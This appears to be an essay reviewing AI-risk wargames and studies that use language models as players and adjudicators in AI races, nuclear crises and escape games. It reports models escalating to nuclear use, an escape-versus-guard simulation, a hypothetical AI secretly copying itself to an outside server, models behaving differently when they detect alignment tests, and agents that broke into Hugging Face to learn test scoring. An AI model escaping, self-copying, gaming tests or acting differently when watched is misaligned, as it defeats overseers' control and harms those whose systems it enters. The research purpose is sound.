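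Many players, however, objected to futures in which one company becomes rich enough to gain lasting control over the world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues grant that the players may have judged the market realistically. They also suggest that such a future seems too alien for people to imagine, and compare it with the power of the East India Company in the 1700s. They discuss the objections under the heading of common misconceptions. The players' resistance is evidence that the exercises do not simply indoctrinate them, but the heading illustrates how easily an organiser can treat disagreement as a failure to learn.

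As a practical safeguard, organisers could have two facilitators with opposing views of AI run the same game for different groups. If each group moved towards its own facilitator's opinion, the organisers would know they were measuring the facilitators' persuasion.

### Learning to race

A game about an AI race might teach players to race. In a blog post from the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA), a player of a large role-playing game about AI ethics suggested that it is easy to neglect your morals when you have material goals. Teams in that game had to consider, for example, whether a country should share its safety methods with competitors to prevent a catastrophe. They often found that doing what they thought was right put them at a disadvantage.

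Playing a role can affect judgement even without prizes. Avin and colleagues mention a 1961 experiment in which people given the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they played. In later research on bargaining, people interpreted the same briefing material in favour of their assigned side. A player who spends four hours as the head of an AI company may therefore come to find the company's reasons for hurrying more convincing.

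The scoring in Intelligence Rising is unlikely to be the only cause of the racing. In early 2020, before the designers added formal conditions for winning, Avin and colleagues reported that players in almost every game put all the resources they could spare into more advanced technology, even when earlier advances had proved dangerous.

It is less clear what players learn from the experience. The designers intend the race as a warning, and some people clearly took it that way, including the facilitators and the player at AI Safety Camp who regretted abandoning cooperation. But these people already worried about AI. A defence official could watch the same race and conclude that their country must win it. The designers' advice can support either reading. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend coordination between rivals, but they also remind decision-makers of Vladimir Putin's claim that the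 leader in AI will rule the world. They cite it to explain why states may consider extreme measures, but the claim is also the standard argument for racing.

Organisers could test whether an exercise changes participants' views by asking them before and after whether they would support a joint pause, then reporting the answers separately for initial supporters and opponents. An average could hide the effect completely if worried players became more cautious and competitive ones more eager to race. Switching players from a government to a company halfway through might also reduce any one role's influence on them.

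### Players who already agree

Many players come to an AI exercise because they are already concerned about the subject. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe their players as mostly young, well educated and affluent. If such players favour strict rules on AI after an exercise, they may have favoured them beforehand, which surveys before play can help reveal. Players who already agree also have less room to change their minds, so testing them could underestimate the effect on sceptics.

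The designers can reply that most of their games were for existing groups, where an employer or teacher may have brought people who would never have signed up alone. These sessions are the most useful to study. An organisation that wants to train 60 officials could pick 30 at random to play this month, have the other 30 play in six months, and survey everyone before the second group plays. Random selection would make the two groups comparable at no extra cost. If the organisation chose the 60 officials itself rather than asking for volunteers, they would include some who think the subject is exaggerated.

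## Can language models take the players' places?

Measuring an exercise's effects takes many groups of people, and few officials have time to play one crisis twenty times. Language models can play the same crisis hundreds of times in a day, and doing so costs far less. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* puts the price of a typical analytical wargame for the US government at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars.

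### How an automated game runs

Snow Globe, software that Hogan and Brennen published in 2024, has any number of language-model players and a program called the *control*, which does the facilitator's job. At the start of each turn, the control sends each player the history of the game so far, a description of its role and a question about what it does next. The player answers in ordinary language and can propose anything. The control then passes all the answers to a language model, which writes a story of what happens over the next month or year. The story becomes part of the history, and the next turn begins. The control can withhold part of the history from a player, for example to keep a company's secret from the government, and a person can take over any role through a web page. In many other systems, players choose from a fixed menu of actions and a program uses rules to determine the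 results.

For HAIWIRE, the exercise about AI incidents, Hogan and Brennen replaced the whole group with a single model. It finished a game in under a minute, where people may need twenty minutes or more, and its answers covered staff and institutions as well as technical repairs. However, using one model leaves out the debate between players. Hogan and Brennen's software can restore some of it by giving players different roles. In another of their exercises, a "lawyer" was more likely to mention legal compliance and a "data scientist" to raise concerns about training data.

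They also simulated a border dispute between two invented countries, 20 times for each of three pairs of leaders. War broke out once when both leaders had instructions to avoid it at all costs, four times when only one did, and 14 times when both had permission to start one. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between four and 14 less than one time in 200, but it could easily explain the difference between one and four. Even the larger gap reveals little about real leaders, because models told to avoid war usually followed that instruction.

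### Models as rival AI companies

The most detailed study of language models in an AI race copies an experiment on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants as competing companies. In each round, both companies simultaneously choose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moves a company forward one step, while unsafe development moves it one and a half steps and earns more immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so it averages nine rounds. The company in front at the end wins 100 points, or the two split the prize if they tie.

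A winner can still lose everything. The probability rises with the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game. A company that finishes behind keeps its small earnings and runs no such risk. If each company makes the same choice in every round, the rules give these average scores:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Safe, against an unsafe rival |
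|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the lowest risk, rushing is the best strategy whatever the rival does. At the two higher levels, a company does best to stay safe if its rival stays safe, but to rush if its rival always rushes. This resembles a pause that both sides want but don't fully trust. The human participants responded less to the level of risk than one might expect, with no clear difference between 60 and 90 per cent. They chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind.

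Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. They compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from people:

| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

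The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, falls between Google's other two. An analyst would conclude that AI companies are careful after using only GPT-5-nano, but that they race after using only a Gemini model. Five of the seven models come from their makers' smaller, cheaper product lines, so the strongest models might play differently.

GPT-5.4-nano looks like a good stand-in for people only on average. Pham and colleagues sorted all 760 records into eleven common patterns of play, plus a remainder that fitted none. People showed all eleven patterns. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fell into the remainder, while every game by Claude Opus 5 followed one of just two patterns, both of which begin with both companies playing safe. Some of this uniformity may arise because each model played against itself. But a simulated race needs a reckless company as well as a typical one, and a model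 that always starts by playing safe will not provide the reckless one.

#### Do the models understand the game?

A model can return a valid move without following the race. Pham and colleagues tested this by asking one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the right payment for a single round. But it correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and the average payoff of a choice only 17 per cent. This is a small model from 2024, and current ones are much better at mathematics, so the result doesn't establish a limit on language models in general. Still, a sensible-looking record of play doesn't prove understanding, so organisers need to check whichever model they use.

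Pham and colleagues also presented the same game through eight stories. They asked Qwen for its single most likely answer each time, which removes most of the randomness. In the story about technology, it never chose unsafe development, whatever the risk. In other stories, with the same rules and payments, it chose the unsafe option up to about a third of the time. A theoretical model of how strategies spread through a population instead predicts that almost everyone plays unsafe at the two lower risks and almost nobody does at the highest.

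In a harder version, the letters P and Q replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe". Six of the stories changed how Qwen played when P meant safe, by as much as 34 percentage points, but none did when Q meant safe. The choice of letter would not affect a player that understood the game. Qwen also failed the comprehension test for this version, so its moves are better evidence of how it handles letters than of how it would run a company.

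In races with three to five companies, describing each company's chief executive in the prompt could reverse the effect of falling behind. With no description, GPT-5-nano followed the human pattern, choosing unsafe development in 20 per cent of its decisions when leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when last. When the prompt described an executive who liked risk, the figures were 63 per cent when leading or tied and 50 per cent when last. An organiser who writes "a bold, ambitious founder" into a role may therefore predetermine a result that the game was meant to test.

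#### Regulators and escaping AIs

Other games add governments or an AI that tries to escape. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses language models as agents in a game about trust in regulation. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), one model tries to escape from a fictional company close to building AGI, and a second tries to stop it. A third turns their plans into a story covering five fictional months, then judges whether the AI escaped.

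An escape game of this kind is much closer to the subject of the human exercises than a race for points is, but its result depends on the narrator. Nobody runs the escaping model's code or tests the guard's defences. If the escaping model's plan is to hide a copy of itself in a routine software update, the narrator decides whether that works, and a fluently written plan may succeed even if it would fail on a real computer. Researchers could run the technical steps on a real, isolated network and use a model only for the human reactions.

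Few published games have language models play the roles in RAND's exercises, where a cabinet, several companies and a foreign government face an AI that has already escaped. The race game shows that such a project would first need to check that each model can follow the crisis, and to word the same briefing in several ways.

### Where does escalation come from?

Language models have been used for longer in military games, where players make decisions about war rather than AI. In the first of two influential studies from 2024, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, models ran eight countries. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) recounts that arms races soon developed, even from a neutral start. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some instances ended in the use of nuclear weapons.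 The worst escalation came from the only model not trained on human feedback, a method in which developers reward the answers that people prefer.

The second study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The simulated teams could be more aggressive than the experts, and they poorly reflected the backgrounds that the researchers gave their members. Models have improved a great deal since, so both studies are better guides to method than to current models' behavior.

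In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three newer models play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Each turn, a model signalled its intentions before choosing an action, which made bluffs easy to spot. It could also remember how its opponent had behaved. The crises included a contest over scarce resources, a territorial stand-off and a fragmenting alliance (Payne, *Shall we play a game?*, 2026). The models produced more than 750,000 words of reasoning. They used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the simulations.

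League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same result but did not get it. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a disputed border and let the models playing them set their own aims. The states staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In the third version, they instructed Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons heavily.

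League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives in a game rather than the character of the model. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead attribute it to training data, which they think contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis down. League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times. Their models started without set goals, unlike Payne's, and could propose any move instead of choosing from a menu. They accept that they cannot say which difference mattered. To separate the two effects, researchers could test all four combinations of goal or no goal and menu or no menu. Running each combination 20 or more times would be easy by the standards of human wargaming.

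A game's rules can produce nuclear war as readily as its players' goals can. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models fought 54 matches on a small grid, where each side tries to destroy the other's base. A rush for nuclear weapons dominated the matches, but usually only one side launched. Ricci attributes this mostly to the rules, under which both sides commit to their launches secretly and simultaneously, so the victim cannot respond. The one-sided launches therefore may not show that the models misunderstand deterrence.

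The same doubt applies when designers build in restraint. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame about NATO and the Arctic in which an AI played Russia. The organisers limited the AI's freedom of action to reflect real strategic constraints and required it to weigh its objectives against one another before making a single national decision each turn. That probably gives human players a more believable opponent, but any caution the AI shows comes partly from the organisers' design.

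In a game about AI, a designer might tell a model to play an AI that puts its survival first. If the model then attacks the humans who try to switch it off, the instruction may be the main reason, as it seems to have been for Red.

### What repetition offers, and what it leaves alone

The strongest reason to use language models is that researchers can rerun a game many times, changing one detail and keeping the rest the same. The experiment suggested earlier, in which only half the groups learn that an AI launched the attack, would need about 1,300 people for 100 committees of RAND's usual size. With language models, a researcher could run it in a day. Even if nobody trusted the simulated answers, they could help the researcher choose the two or three variations worth testing with officials.

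Models may also contribute ideas that the people in a room would miss, because their training data covers most laws, industries and past emergencies. The CIA's *Snow Globe* (2025), a later article about Hogan and Brennen's software, stresses that the software can respond to any move a player makes and invent new injects in response. If a group plans to cut off a data centre, the software could announce that the city's ambulance dispatch runs there, whereas a human facilitator would need to have thought of this beforehand.

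But running a game many times corrects only for luck. A thousand games reduce the margin of error on a 50 per cent result to about 3 percentage points, and a change of wording can easily move the result by more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied only the language of the prompt, and its full title ends with the advice to try Japanese. In its game, two fictional nations compete for a resource called "oranium", and only the model's side has nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote the first nine rounds and left the model to decide the tenth, on a scale from 0 for doing nothing to 10 for a nuclear launch.

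Other recent tests found similar problems. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) lists these deficiencies in the models: their choices vary from run to run and depend on the framing and on the order of the answers. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) finds that models often choose good defences against cyberattacks, but can stray far from them when researchers present the problem slightly differently. People are also sensitive to wording, but a group of officials can ask what a briefing means and argue about it. An organiser who uses models should write each briefing in several ways and report how much the results change.

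Language-model players may also be too similar. If one model plays the president, the rival company and the Chinese government, all three share the same blind spots and may agree too easily. Using different models for different seats would help. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that better models would be enough, because even one that mirrored human decisions would miss how weird people are. In an early game of Intelligence Rising, China's player quietly dropped a clause from a treaty, and the Americans signed it because they were short of time. A language model might try the same trick if somebody suggested it, but it seems less likely than a real negotiator to leave two paragraphs unread because the session was about to end.

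Models may also answer differently when there are signs that they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) examined 20 models' judgements about war, with and without a statement that the questions tested alignment. With the statement, harm to civilians replaced the chance of success as the most important consideration for nine of the models, and military and economic costs counted for less. Even without such a statement, a scenario about a rogue AI is a strong hint, since a model trained on text about AI safety can infer what the organisers are looking for. The paper recommends comparing open tests with less obvious ones.

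Having a model adjudicate saves the most time, but its rulings are the hardest part to check. In Snow Globe, the most common faults were repetition between turns and rulings that invented plans the players had never made. Armed forces are nevertheless trying it. According to War Room (2026), a few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up rulings in the 2026 academic year. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* describes a wargame that tests models as umpires, players' assistants, whole factions and scenario writers.

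Experience with human umpires may help here. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies traditional methods of wargame adjudication to AI judges in general. A simple safeguard would be to have three different models rule on the same plans and send any disagreement to a person. In the earlier shutdown example, two models might rule that the AI is gone while a third accounts for the foreign customers' copies, and that disagreement would be more useful than any of the rulings.

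### Five failures and a demand for proof

Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and sorted games by how much creative freedom they give the players and the adjudicator. They expected language models to surpass human experts at strategic planning one day. A year later, two members of that team reached a much stricter conclusion about relying on such games. Riedl and Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, point out that when models both play and adjudicate, their language determines what each side attempts and also what then becomes true in the game. They name five failures. An invented game about an escaped AI can illustrate them:

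- *Decision laundering*: an official who already wants to nationalise an AI company runs the game until it supports this, then presents the idea as the simulation's finding.
- *Adjudication opacity*: the adjudicator rules that a copy of the AI survived abroad, and nobody can establish why.
- *Role collapse*: after a few turns, the Chinese minister, the chief executive and the escaped AI all reason like the same polite assistant.
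- *Escalation through adjudication*: the government only asks for a list of foreign data centres, but the adjudicator's story has aircraft bombing one.
- *Failure of strategic imagination*: every government forms a task force and every AI heads for the power grid, because these are the familiar moves.

Human exercises can fail in the same ways. In the Cold War game where a Soviet contingency order turned into a nuclear strike, the people running the game caused the escalation. But players can question a human umpire, and colleagues learn the umpire's habits. A language model will also give reasons if asked, but they may have little to do with what produced the ruling.

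Riedl and Matlin conclude that no wargame that uses language models should inform plans, military doctrine, policy or the response to a crisis without an auditable *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular use, and it is auditable if outsiders can check it. For a simulated cabinet crisis, it would presumably include the exact prompts, every run (including those the organisers discarded), the adjudicator's rulings, the results when the prompts are reworded, and a comparison with human groups. They think ordinary benchmarks cannot replace a safety case. For now, they would use open-ended wargames to stress-test models that might influence real decisions, but they don't count passing such a test as a safety case either.

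Their rule would probably cover the game in which members of Congress faced the agent Red Kraken, after which CSIS recommended policies. The rule is stricter than any applied to human exercises. For example, RAND drew up its list of missing capabilities from four sessions without making a formal case that its method was sound.

The strictness makes sense for claims about what is likely, but less so for finding gaps. "The AI escaped in 8,200 of 10,000 simulations" sounds far more authoritative than one facilitator's opinion, even if both rest on a single guess about how AI behaves. But if a simulated lawyer points out that a draft playbook doesn't specify who may enter a data centre, anyone can check the playbook without having to trust the model.

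### A disposition or a learned story?

In War on the Rocks (2026), Panda and Reddie call games played entirely by language models a category error, because wargames exist to study how people think and these games produce data about models. This objection is serious for a nuclear crisis between human leaders, but much weaker when the role is an AI. Organisers of human exercises have to ask a person to imagine how a misaligned AI would act, whereas a language model is at least an AI itself.

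A model's moves in a game may not reveal how it would behave elsewhere. Suppose a model playing a misaligned AI inside a company secretly copies itself to an outside server in the game. It may simply have followed its instructions, as the warlike leaders in Snow Globe did. It may have continued a familiar plot, since models learn from text that includes stories about rogue AIs. Or it may have a disposition to copy itself when it can, which would also show outside the game.

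One game cannot distinguish these explanations, because all three predict the copy. Pham and colleagues' method of keeping the rules and changing the story suggests an experiment that could. The model has the same chance to copy itself in four settings:

| Setting | Following instructions | Continuing a story | Own disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt tells the model to play a misaligned AI | Copies itself | Copies itself | Copies itself |
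| An AI company, with no instruction about aims | Does not | Copies itself | Copies itself |
| A shipping firm where the model schedules cargo | Does not | Does not | Copies itself |
| Ordinary work with real tools in a sealed network, and no mention of a game | Does not | Only if the work resembles the story | Copies itself |

The experiment would need a comprehension check in every setting, because a model that failed to notice the server would otherwise look harmless. The settings should also vary in how much they resemble a test. The most worrying model would be one that copies itself only when nothing suggests a test. A model that never copies itself might have recognised all four settings as tests, so finding a disposition would be more convincing than finding none. Several models should take part, since a plot they all follow probably comes from text they were all trained on.

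The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 come closest to the last setting. Nobody had asked them to play a villain, and they mainly aimed to learn how a test was scored, which is not a standard plot in fiction about AI. Their actions are better evidence of how such agents behave than any performance as a rogue AI.

Even if the experiment suggested that a model was acting out a learned story, the danger would be real. Developers run their newest models inside their own companies, where employees discuss shutting the models down and the models have access to servers. A model that acts out the story there has real tools to do it with.
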